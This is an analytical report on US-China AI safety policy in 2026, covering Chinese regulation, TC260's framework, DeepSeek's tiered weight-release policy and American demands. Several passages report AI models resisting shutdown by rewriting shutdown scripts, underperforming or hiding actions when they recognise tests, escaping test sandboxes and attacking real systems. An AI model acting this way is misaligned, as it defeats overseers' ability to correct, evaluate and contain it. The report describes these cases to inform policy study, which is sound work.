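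Much of what China offers developing countries is practical, including computing power, training, and AI applications light enough to run on modest equipment. Qing cites World Bank figures showing that a few developed countries have 87% of large models, 86% of AI start-ups and 91% of the industry's venture capital. It isn't clear how these figures treat China, which calls itself a developing country and makes many of the most used models. Lin Jian was responding partly to The Economist in July, after it called Chinese open-source AI a "trap". China gains customers and influence by giving models away, but a university in a poor country also gains a capable model that it can run itself and that no foreign company can switch off. The United States has not offered much that competes with this.

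The plan has two serious weaknesses as a response to the American requests. One is that it is likely to be slow. Qing complains in the essay that negotiating a global technical standard often takes years and that the UN struggles to coordinate the many bodies working on AI. Z.ai, by comparison, took about two months to go from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3.

Qing wants every country to choose its own way of regulating AI, which would leave the Chinese government to decide which safeguards Chinese developers need. Qing also suggests starting with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, and building trust from there. This is a sensible way to begin if the two sides can't agree on anything harder, but it postpones dealing with the dangers that Qing treats as most alarming in the same essay.

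The alternative has one clear advantage over talks between two governments, which is that other countries harmed by AI incidents would have a say.

### How the official warnings have grown

Chinese documents have mentioned loss of control since September 2024. The first version of the safety framework said it couldn't rule out that AI might one day acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for power. A year later, an expert commentary on the internet regulator's website described loss of control as a future risk to human survival.

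On 1 September 2026, Wang Lihong, a senior official at the regulator, listed five kinds of AI risk at a press conference. One was that jumps in capability were overturning the usual approach to safety and that "extreme loss of control risks" were now appearing, according to TMTPost's *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026). Wang urged particular vigilance about frontier models that get out of test environments and attack real systems, which fits what OpenAI's agents had done to Hugging Face. The list also included misuse and "technological hegemony", so the regulator was raising American power alongside loss of control even in a technical briefing.

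Chen Yixin's essay followed on 13 September, in the regulator's own magazine. It is the most detailed public account of how China's security services see the threat. He describes six risks:

- hostile forces using fake videos and automated accounts to spread rumours and undermine the political system;
- AI that finds software flaws and builds attacks much faster than people can;
- foreign spies collecting secrets and personal data, helped by Chinese users who put sensitive material into foreign AI products;
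- countries with a lead in AI using export controls and closed systems to hold others back;
- biased, opaque or automated decisions that existing laws can't deal with;
- AI taking a central part in war.

Chen named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking that he said endangered China's critical infrastructure. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) notes that he didn't accuse anyone of using either model against China. *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* (Stan, 2026) reports that Chinese officials had been privately anxious about Mythos since at least the summer.

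Chen and Bessent both expect AI to make serious attacks cheap and easy, and both worry about power stations and banks, but they disagree about whose models to fear. Many Americans regard Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos as an example of responsible behaviour. To a Chinese security official, it may look like a foreign power keeping a weapon for itself and its allies. More safeguards on Chinese open-weight models would not ease that worry, and might add to it if they left Chinese defenders with weaker tools.

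Chen's remedies were also mostly domestic. According to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国国安部长陈一新提AI六大风险* (2026), he wanted a national platform for supervising AI safety, regular guidance on risks, and more research on chips and other core technology. He put international cooperation near the end of his list.

The *Qiushi* essay described a more extreme worst case than either official did. Qing wrote that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations during an "intelligence explosion", which could threaten human survival. The essay also described criminals using AI to attack water and electricity systems in several cities during 2026, and others using open-source tools to mass-produce fake content. This is among the clearest acknowledgements in an authoritative Chinese publication that easily available tools help criminals.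 Qing proposed developing better detection tools and sharing them openly, along with risk warnings and emergency response, but didn't propose limits on publishing models.

### Rival readings

China specialists disagree about how significant the essay is. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calls it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. A more cautious reading is that the essay gives the journal's own view and doesn't signal a policy change. Some Chinese readers also take the key phrase, 智能爆发, more loosely as a "burst" of intelligence, which would make the passage less dramatic.

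The cautious reading seems better on policy, because the essay doesn't call for slowing down and the commentary on the regulator's website had already raised human survival in 2025. Chinese developers also talk openly about building systems that improve themselves, and Z.ai wants its next model to be "fully self-training". But Sheehan is probably right that the wording matters. The older documents described a possible future, while Qing wrote that the signs were already there. *Qiushi*'s website republished the passage on 27 November, so its editors evidently didn't consider it a mistake.

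Henry Gao, a law professor at Singapore Management University, reads Chen's essay more pessimistically. He thinks Chen drew a red line before the September talks and showed that Beijing treats AI safety as a contest with an adversary. World Journal's *中國國安部長警告* (2026), citing The New York Times, reports Gao's view that Chen was telling Chinese companies and foreign rivals that China would never trade data sovereignty or political security for an international safety agreement. The results of the talks are consistent with this, because the incident channel doesn't require China to open its data or its companies to anyone. But a state security minister's job is to look for foreign threats, so the essay may reflect his ministry's views more than those of the whole leadership.

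Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, is more optimistic. He told CNA that Chinese and American experts "largely agree on AI risks" and differ mainly in how they frame and rank them. His organisation works to bring the two sides together, and the experts he describes don't make the final decisions. Still, an American safety researcher might well have given the same warning as Wang about models escaping test environments. The warning also applies to Chinese models, as British researchers reported in August that Kimi K3 had bypassed a testing sandbox at UK AISI. Xinhua's September review of AI mentions incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic but none involving a Chinese model.

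Another view is that China's leaders don't worry enough because they trust the national internet firewall to keep runaway agents out. This view rests on one anonymous source who spoke to Nikkei. The public warnings from Wang and Chen suggest at least some officials don't feel protected, but they don't establish what Xi and his closest colleagues believe.

If the leadership does think this way, it is wrong about the danger from open-weight models. The firewall filters traffic that crosses the border. A criminal in Guangzhou can use a copy of GLM-5.3 to attack a local hospital without sending anything across the border, and an agent that escaped from a laboratory in Beijing would already be inside the firewall.

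## What do Chinese rules and companies do about the same risks?

Chinese law regulates public AI services closely, but it mainly covers the content they show users. A developer that only publishes weights may not have to file anything. Voluntary guidance from TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee, now lists most of the dangers that worry American officials. Some companies do more than the rules require. In December 2026 DeepSeek published a policy under which it may withhold the weights of its most capable models, though DeepSeek itself will judge whether a model is safe enough to publish.

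### What a public AI service must file

The main binding rules are the Interim Measures for generative AI services, which took effect in August 2023. They cover anyone who uses generative AI to offer text, images, audio or video to the public in China, including through a programming interface. A company that wants to launch a chatbot there has to do roughly the following:

- Test the service and write a safety assessment, which runs to more than 100 pages according to ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety*.
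- Submit the assessment to the internet regulator, which periodically publishes a list of the services it has registered.
- Register the algorithm, with a description of how it works.
- Watch for illegal content after launch. If the service produces any, the company must remove it, correct the model and report to the authorities.
- Cooperate with inspections. Officials can ask where the training data came from, how much there was, how people labelled it and how the algorithm works.

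Companies have made more than 6,000 filings, including 67 by Alibaba and three by DeepSeek. None of these steps requires a company to publish its test results.

ChinaTalk's *China's GenAI Content Security Standard* says the technical standard behind the safety assessment defines 31 risks and concentrates on "content security", which includes political censorship. Developers must filter their training data and monitor what users ask and what the model answers. They run the required tests themselves. In the 2024 version, a model had to refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should not answer. The introduction to that version also told companies to pay attention to malware, biological weapons and AI that deceives people or copies itself, but set no tests for them.

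The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard on the same subject, took effect in November 2025. It is formally voluntary, but a company that ignored it would probably find registration difficult.

This emphasis may help explain why Chinese models refuse so few dangerous questions about biology. Chinese developers know how to train models to refuse, and have had to do so for political subjects, but nobody has required them to show the same results for questions about viruses.

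Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment says in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* that the approvals worked like licences in 2023 and have since become more like registration. Companies still spend many hours on the tests, nearly all of them on content. But he thinks this bureaucracy has left China about as well prepared as a country can be for AI-enabled cyberattacks, once the leadership considers them as serious a threat as content.

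Compliance Week makes a similar argument. Regulators already collect information about training data, algorithms and safety controls when they inspect a company. They could extend the filing to cover models' hacking ability and autonomy by issuing new standards on what triggers a review and what evidence a developer must submit, without needing a new legal theory. That seems right for hosted services, but downloadable weights are harder to cover because the launch of a service triggers the filing requirement.

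### Why downloadable weights may fall outside

The Interim Measures exempt companies and research institutions that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in China. If a laboratory in Hangzhou posts a model on Hugging Face but runs no service of its own, the measures don't clearly treat that as providing a service. A company in Shanghai that builds a public chatbot on the model has to file. Someone who runs the model privately to attack a bank offers no service, so no safety assessment takes place.

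The gap is narrower in practice because DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and the other large developers also run chat services in China and have to register them. But registration applies to the service, which has filters around the model. Developers release the weights without those filters, so regulators may have checked only the safer version of the product. No published rule appears to require a separate check before a developer releases weights.

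Chinese officials also have informal power over companies that American officials lack. A phone call from the internet regulator could probably delay a release, and outsiders might never learn of it. The written rules are therefore an incomplete guide to what a Chinese developer feels free to publish.

### TC260's framework of September 2026

TC260 released the third version of its framework on 14 September 2026, at the opening of China's national cybersecurity week. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that research institutes and companies helped write it under the internet regulator's guidance. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) notes that the previous version already reflected growing concern about abuse of open-source models and loss of control over AI.

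TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) is much more specific about both. It describes models that rewrote or disabled a shutdown script to continue a task. It also describes models that recognised a test and deliberately did worse or hid what they had done, and models that broke out of an isolated test environment and attacked real systems to improve their scores. The last example closely resembles the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face, though TC260 names no company. In the preface, TC260 writes that AI shows signs of improving itself recursively, and that people should watch whether its speed and direction will exceed human control.

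TC260's technical experts, who advise the Chinese government, also discuss open models, and they come closer to the American concern than any Chinese diplomat has. They write that users may remove, weaken or bypass the safeguards in open-source models, and that developers can't repair every copy afterwards. In the same paragraph, they criticise closed models because outsiders can't easily audit their safeguards. A later section describes how AI lets people launch complex cyberattacks by giving instructions in ordinary language.

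But the framework is guidance. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun described it as setting out recommendations, according to PTI's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). The research firm SemiAnalysis found that it imposes no duties linked to a model's capability. A developer could ignore the passage on open models without breaking any rule in the framework.

TC260's priorities differ from Washington's in other ways. It calls innovation the first priority, and it counts export controls by "individual countries" as a safety risk because they could cut off the supply of chips and software. OhmyNews, a South Korean news site, reports that the framework also lists ideological security and cultural diversity among the risks and sorts risks into five grades. For AI agents, TC260 recommends a unique identity, only the permissions the task needs, and human approval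 for dangerous operations.

The framework could still become important. TC260 also writes national standards, and OhmyNews describes a path from the framework to those standards, then to industry rules and finally company practice. If TC260 turned the passage on open models into a standard with tests, and the regulator used it when deciding on registrations, Chinese developers would face a real requirement. There seems to be no published timetable for this.

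### DeepSeek's release policy

DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its frontier risk policy on 3 December 2026. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describes the policy as China's first written specifically for open-weight releases. It covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation (such as persuading or deceiving people on a large scale), and loss of control, which includes models that copy or improve themselves.

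DeepSeek compares each new model with two reference points, the strongest open-weight model and the best closed models available. It does this separately for each area, because a model with mediocre overall scores could still be unusually good at hacking. The result is one of three levels, which ITHome sets out:

| Level | The model's ability in a risk area | Conditions for a hosted service | Conditions for publishing the weights |
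|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Standard procedures | Standard procedures |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | Red-line analysis, measures to reduce the risk, and explicit approval | The same, plus tests without service filters and consideration of a release in stages |
| L3 | Equal to or above the frontier | Red-line analysis and a separate approval | No release unless DeepSeek documents a sufficient safety margin below its red lines |

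In a red-line analysis, DeepSeek assesses how close a model would bring someone to an outcome the company considers unacceptable. It then judges whether the risk that remains after precautions is far enough from that red line. If it isn't, DeepSeek can delay the release, publish a different version or limit some of the model's abilities, according to the Russian edition of the business magazine Inc.

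TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports that candidates for open release must be tested without DeepSeek's service filters, because downloaded copies lack them. This is the right starting point, but DeepSeek would also need to test a version with the trained refusals removed. The published accounts don't mention such a test.

DeepSeek approves hosted and open releases separately. Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) explains that permission to offer a model through the website or programming interface does not include permission to publish its files. A model could therefore remain available only as a hosted service indefinitely.

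Under DeepSeek's risk management policy, an ethics committee must approve any open release at L2 or L3. According to Bnews' *DeepSeek công bố chính sách quản lý rủi ro AI*, the committee will have at least seven members, possibly including outside experts, and DeepSeek will review the policy at least once a year. The people who evaluate models must be organisationally independent of those who release them. Future model cards must explain which risks DeepSeek evaluated and why it decided to publish.

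### One model at two levels

The policy is easier to judge with an example. Suppose that DeepSeek has a new model and uses one test for biology and one for hacking. (All the scores are invented.)

| Risk area | Strongest open-weight model | Best closed model | DeepSeek's new model | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 60% | 75% | 50% | L1 |
| Hacking | 30% | 50% | 55% | L3 |

Based on the biology result alone, DeepSeek could publish the weights under its standard procedures. But the same weights also contain the model's hacking ability, so the L3 result for hacking means they stay private unless DeepSeek can show a safety margin. DeepSeek could still offer the model as a hosted service.

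DeepSeek could also try to reduce the model's hacking ability, as Moonshot did. Lowering the score from 55% to 45% would be enough to move the model to L2, and DeepSeek could then publish it after meeting the L2 conditions.

The level can also fall without any change to the model. If an American company releases a closed model that scores 65% on hacking, DeepSeek's model, at 55%, is no longer at the frontier and becomes L2. If another Chinese company then publishes the weights of a model that scores 60%, DeepSeek's model becomes L1. DeepSeek could then release the same weights it had withheld a few months earlier, without a red-line analysis.

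There is a reasonable argument for this. If criminals can already download a stronger model, a weaker one probably gives them little that is new. And if DeepSeek kept to an absolute limit after a rival had passed it, DeepSeek would lose users without keeping the ability out of anyone's hands.

However, the argument depends on attackers choosing the strongest model they can get. The attacker in South Korea had GLM-5.3 but relied mainly on the weaker V4.1-Flash. A weaker model can be cheaper, faster or easier to run, and can still do harm. The rule also lets the least careful developer set the standard for everyone else. If a rival published a model that crossed DeepSeek's red line, DeepSeek could then release a slightly weaker one.

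DeepSeek has more room for judgement than the three levels suggest, because a model's level can depend on which test is used. V4.1-Flash would look like one of the leading open-weight models on Moonshot's exploitation test, but would clearly be L1 on Anthropic's internal benchmark. It is also unclear whether the frontier includes closed models that only selected defenders can use, such as Mythos Preview.

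The safety margin is the least transparent part. ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits and does not commit to publishing its full analysis for the most capable models. The company will set the red line, measure how close its models are to it and decide whether the margin is sufficient. American developers also mostly judge their own compliance, but a bad judgement matters more when a company releases model weights, because a hosted service can be corrected later.

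DeepSeek has not yet said that it will withhold any particular model. The policy will matter much more once the company has a strong model, commercial reasons to publish it, and an analysis with a recommendation not to.

### Where the red lines come from

DeepSeek's policy refers to red-line categories in the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework 2.0, which Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Laboratory wrote. They published the first version in July 2025. It divides models into three zones. In the green zone, a developer can deploy a model and keep monitoring it. In the yellow zone, the developer must strengthen its safeguards and control access, and in the red zone it should suspend deployment, development or both.

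The framework's users choose a model's zone based on its abilities, the people who might misuse it and the environment in which it will run. The same weights can therefore be more dangerous in an open release than behind a monitored service. DeepSeek's separate approvals are based on the same idea. Unlike the zones, however, DeepSeek's levels depend on what rivals have released rather than on danger, so a model in the red zone could still be L1 if a stronger open-weight model already existed. DeepSeek could close this gap by doing a red-line analysis for every model it plans to publish.

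Concordia AI has an unusual number of roles here. It helped write this framework, wrote another for open-weight models with Z.ai, and evaluated a DeepSeek model at DeepSeek's request. Few Chinese organisations have this expertise, so some overlap is probably unavoidable, but it gives one small group a lot of influence over both the standards and the tests.

### What the companies have promised and published

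Chinese companies made general promises well before the 2026 talks. In December 2024, DeepSeek and 16 others signed a set of AI Safety Commitments, which Carnegie Endowment (2025) compared with those international companies had made in Seoul that May. The Chinese signatories promised to look for severe threats by attacking their own models, to be open about the abilities and limits of frontier models, and to set up internal safety organisations. At first, the promises do not seem to have had much effect on what companies published. In September 2025, a person familiar with DeepSeek's work said that it tested for frontier risks internally, and SCMP's *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for ‘frontier risks’, source says* (2025) noted that Chinese companies did not announce such findings.

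The companies have published more since August 2026, but the kind of information varies:

| Company | What it has published | Outside evaluation it arranged |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Its release policy | Concordia AI evaluated V4 Pro |
| Z.ai | A warning about GLM-5.3's hacking ability; a risk framework written with Concordia AI | Yes |
| Tencent | An account of the training data it filtered out of Hy4; a promise of system cards | Yes |
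| Moonshot | Hacking scores for K3.1 Pro with and without its cuts to the training data | None apparent |
| Alibaba | Results of internal safety tests on Qwen4-Max | None apparent |

Hoje Macau's *Modelo da DeepSeek ultrapassou tentativas de desactivação* (2026) reports that Tencent and Z.ai had recently used outside evaluators, and that DeepSeek promised not to revise or veto Concordia AI's conclusions. Concordia AI found that the August version of DeepSeek's V4 Pro was substantially safer than the April version, although it still resisted some attempts to shut it down. The researchers warned that technically skilled users could get around the safeguards behind the improvements.

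DeepSeek commissioned that evaluation and may also have paid for it, so fully independent tests are useful too. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* reports that Fangcun AI, a safety company in Beijing, ran 34 tests on a version of V4.1 Flash in October without money, free computing or special access from DeepSeek. Fangcun also found improvements and remaining problems, but cautioned that the model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested. Researchers at Fudan University found the same ability in several leading Chinese and Western models, which makes reassuring results from any such test less reliable.

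Li Xiaojian, chief executive of the Chinese company Fangcun, predicts in Global Times' *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety* that independent evaluation will become more important. Fangcun sells AI safety, so it has a commercial interest in that prediction. Still, it published criticism of China's best-known AI developer, and Global Times, a state newspaper, gave it a friendly interview. That suggests the authorities don't object to outside testing in principle.

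Public reporting of incidents looks weaker. Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, notes in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that Chinese companies must report serious incidents to the authorities but not to the public. He reviewed Chinese labs' technical papers and found accounts of agents exploiting network access that their test environments allowed, and sometimes crashing internal systems. None described an agent escaping a properly secured environment or damaging someone else's systems. There may have been no such cases, or the companies may have kept them private.

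Z.ai set up a public list of software flaws that GLM-5.3 had found and said all of them were already known. The list later disappeared from its website, and Z.ai now plans to publish findings through state vulnerability databases. Colville takes this as a sign that disclosure depends on the government even when a company is willing.

### How much do companies disclose?

The most quoted figure is that Chinese developers published safety results for only 3.6% of their models. It comes from SemiAnalysis, and most newspapers took it from Baptista's Reuters story, *Selon un rapport, les développeurs chinois d'IA ne publient les résultats*. SemiAnalysis looked at 857 models that nine companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It found safety results for 31 of them, but the companies had published those results by launch day for only nine. It found no safety disclosure for 813.

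The percentages depend heavily on how SemiAnalysis counted models. Arab48 explains that the total includes 741 models meant for products and 116 research models, and that SemiAnalysis did not apply a main model's result to its other sizes and versions. A company that tested its flagship thoroughly and published everything would score 10% if it also released nine smaller versions without separate results. Alibaba, which releases Qwen models in many sizes, would look worse under this rule than a company with one model. SemiAnalysis warned against using the percentages to rank companies by safety.

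The total also goes back to 2021, when few developers anywhere published tests of dangerous capabilities and few models had any. The report gives no comparable figure for American companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety reports for major models, as The Indian Express notes, but probably not for every small variant either. So readers can't use the 3.6% figure to measure how much less Chinese developers disclose than American ones.

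SemiAnalysis found that no frontier text model from a major Chinese developer had public tests for hacking, biology and loss of control. This finding is more informative because it covers only frontier models, so the inclusion of small models can't explain it. It may be out of date, since Concordia AI's evaluation of DeepSeek's V4 Pro covers all three subjects. But Concordia AI published that evaluation in late November, about three months after DeepSeek released the version it tested, too late to help anyone decide whether the release was wise.

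Other scorecards show similar results. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists 12 companies that had published a policy for frontier risks by December 2025, and none was from mainland China. Z.ai, then called Zhipu AI, was one of the 16 companies that promised such a policy in Seoul in May 2024. DeepSeek's new policy would belong on an updated list, though it lacks fixed capability thresholds like those METR found in the policies it first studied.

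Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, also from December 2025, gave DeepSeek no credit for explaining how it acquired its training data. DeepSeek had disclosed that it used web pages, e-books and licensed data, so the standard was fairly demanding. The score measures transparency in general, so it is weak evidence about safety testing.

Chinese AI models undergo more safety testing than is made public. CAICT, a research institute under the industry ministry, has run safety evaluations since April 2024 and works with the Chinese AI industry alliance to get companies to take part. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes these evaluations as the clear leader among Chinese ones for regular updates. Chinese regulators may therefore know considerably more about these models than the public does, which would be somewhat useful for the incident channel but would do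 little to help a hospital choose a model.

### What caused the change?

American pressure may be one reason DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot took new safety measures, but too much else happened in the same three months to be sure. The timing seems to fit, since the companies acted after Bessent and He met on 20 September and Khanna wrote to all three on 28 September. In the same period, however, TC260 released its framework, an attacker used a DeepSeek model against South Korean banks, and the American government removed DeepSeek from its systems. None of the companies appears to have credited an American request, though they would have political reasons not to.

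Z.ai's behaviour is better evidence that American requests weren't necessary. It delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights in August, before the September talks, because of the model's hacking ability. Moonshot also described its cuts as a response to what it had measured in training. The companies themselves attribute these steps to rising capability, which also fits the order of events best.

Capability explains only part of the change, because it had been rising for years while companies published little. Chinese regulators probably account for some of the rest. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, based on conversations around the July conference in Shanghai, found that Chinese labs generally treated safety as a matter of compliance and that the authorities were still mainly concerned with content. If labs see safety this way, they should change their behaviour when the authorities'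 concerns change. Actualno, a Bulgarian news site, attributes DeepSeek's policy directly to the new framework and to the spread of agents that act on their own. The government's proposal to control exports of AI tools capable of hacking gave companies another reason to act, since they might have to show that a model's weights were harmless enough to export.

DeepSeek's policy resembles European law in its wording. It uses the term "systemic risk", which is what the European Union's AI Act calls the dangers of the most capable general-purpose models. Its four risk areas also closely match those in the EU's code of practice: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, and its exemptions for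 open-source models don't apply to models with systemic risk. Based on the rough estimate given earlier for Kimi K3, the largest Chinese models may already exceed the EU threshold. The resemblance suggests but doesn't prove that DeepSeek wrote the policy with EU regulators in mind, since it could have taken the categories from Chinese or international researchers.

There is little evidence that customers asked for the change. Businesses that want to run models on their own machines would be worse off if DeepSeek kept its best models on its own servers. Some customers may want safety tests before they buy a hosted service, but no large customer seems to have publicly demanded them.

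The evidence best supports rising capability as the main cause of the change. Chinese regulators shaped how companies responded, and European law probably influenced DeepSeek's terms. American requests may have sped things up or made a public announcement more attractive. The Chinese government's support for open weights limits how far the change is likely to go. In the Trivium China Podcast episode *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium argues that publishing weights has become a geopolitical position for China, and that only a major security incident could change it. She expects that the government would then close off access and share little about what had happened.

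## Do the demands serve safety or competition?

The demands serve both, but some serve safety more than others. The warnings about hacking rest on tests that people outside the US government have largely confirmed, and the warnings would be worth acting on whoever made them. The chip controls and threats of sanctions are mainly meant to keep the United States ahead, and Chinese developers cannot escape them by adding safeguards. The motives are hard to separate because some Americans, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, think an American lead is itself a safety measure.

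### The case that it is about competition

The officials who want Chinese labs to cooperate on safety are also restricting their computing power. Bessent runs the AI dialogue. His department and the National Security Council wrote the November chip rule that the Commerce Department issued, according to Rhodium Group's 2 December research note, *Recursive Self-Denial*. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that the rule requires licences to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies headquartered in the United States. The rule therefore burdens American cloud companies less than their foreign rivals.

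The administration also opposes general rules for AI. At a summit in India in February 2026, it promoted American AI exports and rejected global AI governance, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). In early September it urged the G20 not to write AI rules, while preparing to raise the safety of Chinese models with Beijing. The G20's *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), issued in North Carolina that week, opens with productivity and competitiveness.

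Bessent has linked the talks to competition with China. On 14 May he told CNBC that it was "of utmost importance" for the United States to keep its lead in AI, and that Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails because of that lead. He didn't think there would be any talks if China were ahead. He planned to take American best practices and "U.S. values" and "roll those out to the world" (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*).

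The demands could also serve the commercial interests of OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell access to closed models while Chinese companies give away models that are nearly as good. China's six leading AI companies together earn only about a tenth of what those two do, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, so they haven't taken much revenue directly. But free models limit what anyone can charge. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and talking about a market worth $30 trillion when Amodei called for a slower pace. Roytburg notes that the kind of safety regime Anthropic and OpenAI propose, with extensive testing and verification, would be easiest for a few well-funded companies to meet.

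Some of the sharpest suspicion comes from within the American industry. After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, supporters of open models blamed Anthropic in particular for pushing the administration towards closed ones, according to ChinaTechNews' *Dario Amodei Says He's Not Against Open Models* (2026). Amodei replied that they had misunderstood him and that his objection was to selling chips to China. Developing countries have a similar worry. Pakistan's foreign minister told the UN Security Council in September that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology".

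### The case that it is about safety

Even if all of that were true, the risk would be just as large. GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, built exploits about as often as a model that Anthropic had refused to release generally. An attacker has already used GLM-5.3, along with other models, against South Korean financial companies. British testers and private firms have also measured Chinese models' hacking ability, and their results broadly agree with CAISI's.

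Downloaded models also cross borders, so a safeguard that Z.ai builds into its weights would protect a hospital in Guangzhou as much as one in Ohio. In Hass and Chan's *Can the US and China cooperate on AI?*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a policy institute in Washington, argues that terrorists and criminals could target both countries, so the two can work on this without trusting each other. Chris McGuire, who wants much tougher chip controls, agrees that both countries have an interest in stopping the release of models that could help someone build a biological weapon.

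Chinese organizations have reached similar conclusions, apparently without American prompting, which suggests that the danger is not an American invention. TC260's experts wrote that users can strip the safeguards from open models and that developers can't repair every copy. Moonshot removed security material from its training data after measuring what its model could do.

On balance, the safety case for the demands is strong for hacking and weaker for biology, where nobody has shown that the models would let an amateur do the laboratory work. It supports asking Chinese developers to take precautions, but it doesn't by itself justify restricting Chinese access to chips. People who use evidence about hacking to defend both are claiming too much.

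### What the administration asks of American labs

One way to judge a government's demands on foreign developers is to compare them with what it asks of developers at home. Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, five days after Trump met Xi in Washington. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

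The companies promised four layers of checks. They will monitor their models during training and deployment for dangers in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and make sure the models don't "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". An internal team will check that this monitoring works, an independent auditor or evaluator will check it again, and a board committee will receive the reports. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the text, which also says it "may make sense" to turn these steps into law later. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no government-appointed auditor or common testing method.

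| | American labs, under the Accord | Chinese labs, in US officials' remarks and reported proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | Monitor models for hacking, biological and chemical dangers; prevent unintended break-ins | "Police themselves" and share information about attacks |
| Outside checks | An independent auditor or evaluator | An exchange of testing methods between the governments |
| Who sees the results | A committee of the company's board | Not specified |
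| Legal force | Voluntary | None so far |
| Penalties in the background | None in the Accord | Sanctions and the Entity List, over distillation |

Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms for American companies as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and policing themselves. The reported proposal for Chinese labs is almost word for word the same. The charge of a double standard therefore holds for the penalties but is weaker for safeguards, because officials have asked Chinese companies for no more than they ask of American ones, and perhaps for less. Khanna's letters ask for much more, but he doesn't speak for the administration.

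The Accord also doesn't address what happens after somebody downloads a model, which is the focus of the American complaint about China. Its four layers suit a company that runs its own models, but Meta and Nvidia both publish model weights.

Other federal measures are similarly light. Trump's officials cut the voluntary review period from 90 days in an earlier draft to 30 days in his June order, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026). Giga.law's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House* reports that the three companies have agreed to let CAISI test early versions of their AI models.

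In one exception to this pattern, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a private letter in June 2026 restricting foreigners' access to Claude Fable 5, and the model went offline three days after its launch. ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* reports that the letter was apparently prompted by a jailbreak that Amazon's chief executive had raised with the administration. If so, officials acted against the most powerful American model over the same kind of weakness they criticize in Chinese models, and their action hurt an American company.

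Programmable Mutter's *What the Anthropic fight says about AI regulation* recounts that some commentators thought the administration was using export controls to punish Anthropic, while others thought the company had got the regulation it had asked for. The article argues that the real problem with export controls as a safety tool is officials' discretion to apply them privately and without stating a standard. A Chinese company watching the episode would have learned that American officials can act quickly on safety, but not what a developer must do to satisfy them.

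### The distillation advisory

The National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA set out their accusation on 8 September in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They accept that distillation is a "legitimate and useful technique" but object to how six companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai) carried it out.

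According to the agencies, the companies buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among developers. They send requests through "transfer stations", resellers that hide where a request comes from, and switch routes when one is blocked. They ask the American model to show its reasoning step by step and then train their own models on the answers. The agencies write that the six firms collected billions of tokens this way, "likely with Chinese government awareness", and call distillation the core of the firms' development strategy.

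The basic claim has decent support. According to Lawfare, Anthropic reported in February that Chinese labs had generated 16 million exchanges with Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The "core" claim is harder to assess. Ten billion tokens would be less than 0.1% of the 14.8 trillion DeepSeek used to train V3, but volume is a poor guide because a small amount of very good material late in training can teach a model a lot.

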